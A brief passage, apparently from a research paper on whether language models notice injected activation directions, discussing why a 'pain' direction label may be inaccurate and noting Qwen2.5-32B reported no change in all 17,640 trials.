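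The label "pain" may be inaccurate. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel:" with this direction applied, it wrote words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but never a word for physical pain. If a model noticed something like shame, none of the five options would have matched. But this can't explain most of the failures, because the models usually answered that nothing had changed. Qwen2.5-32B without the adapter gave that answer in all 17,640 of its reports in the main experiment.
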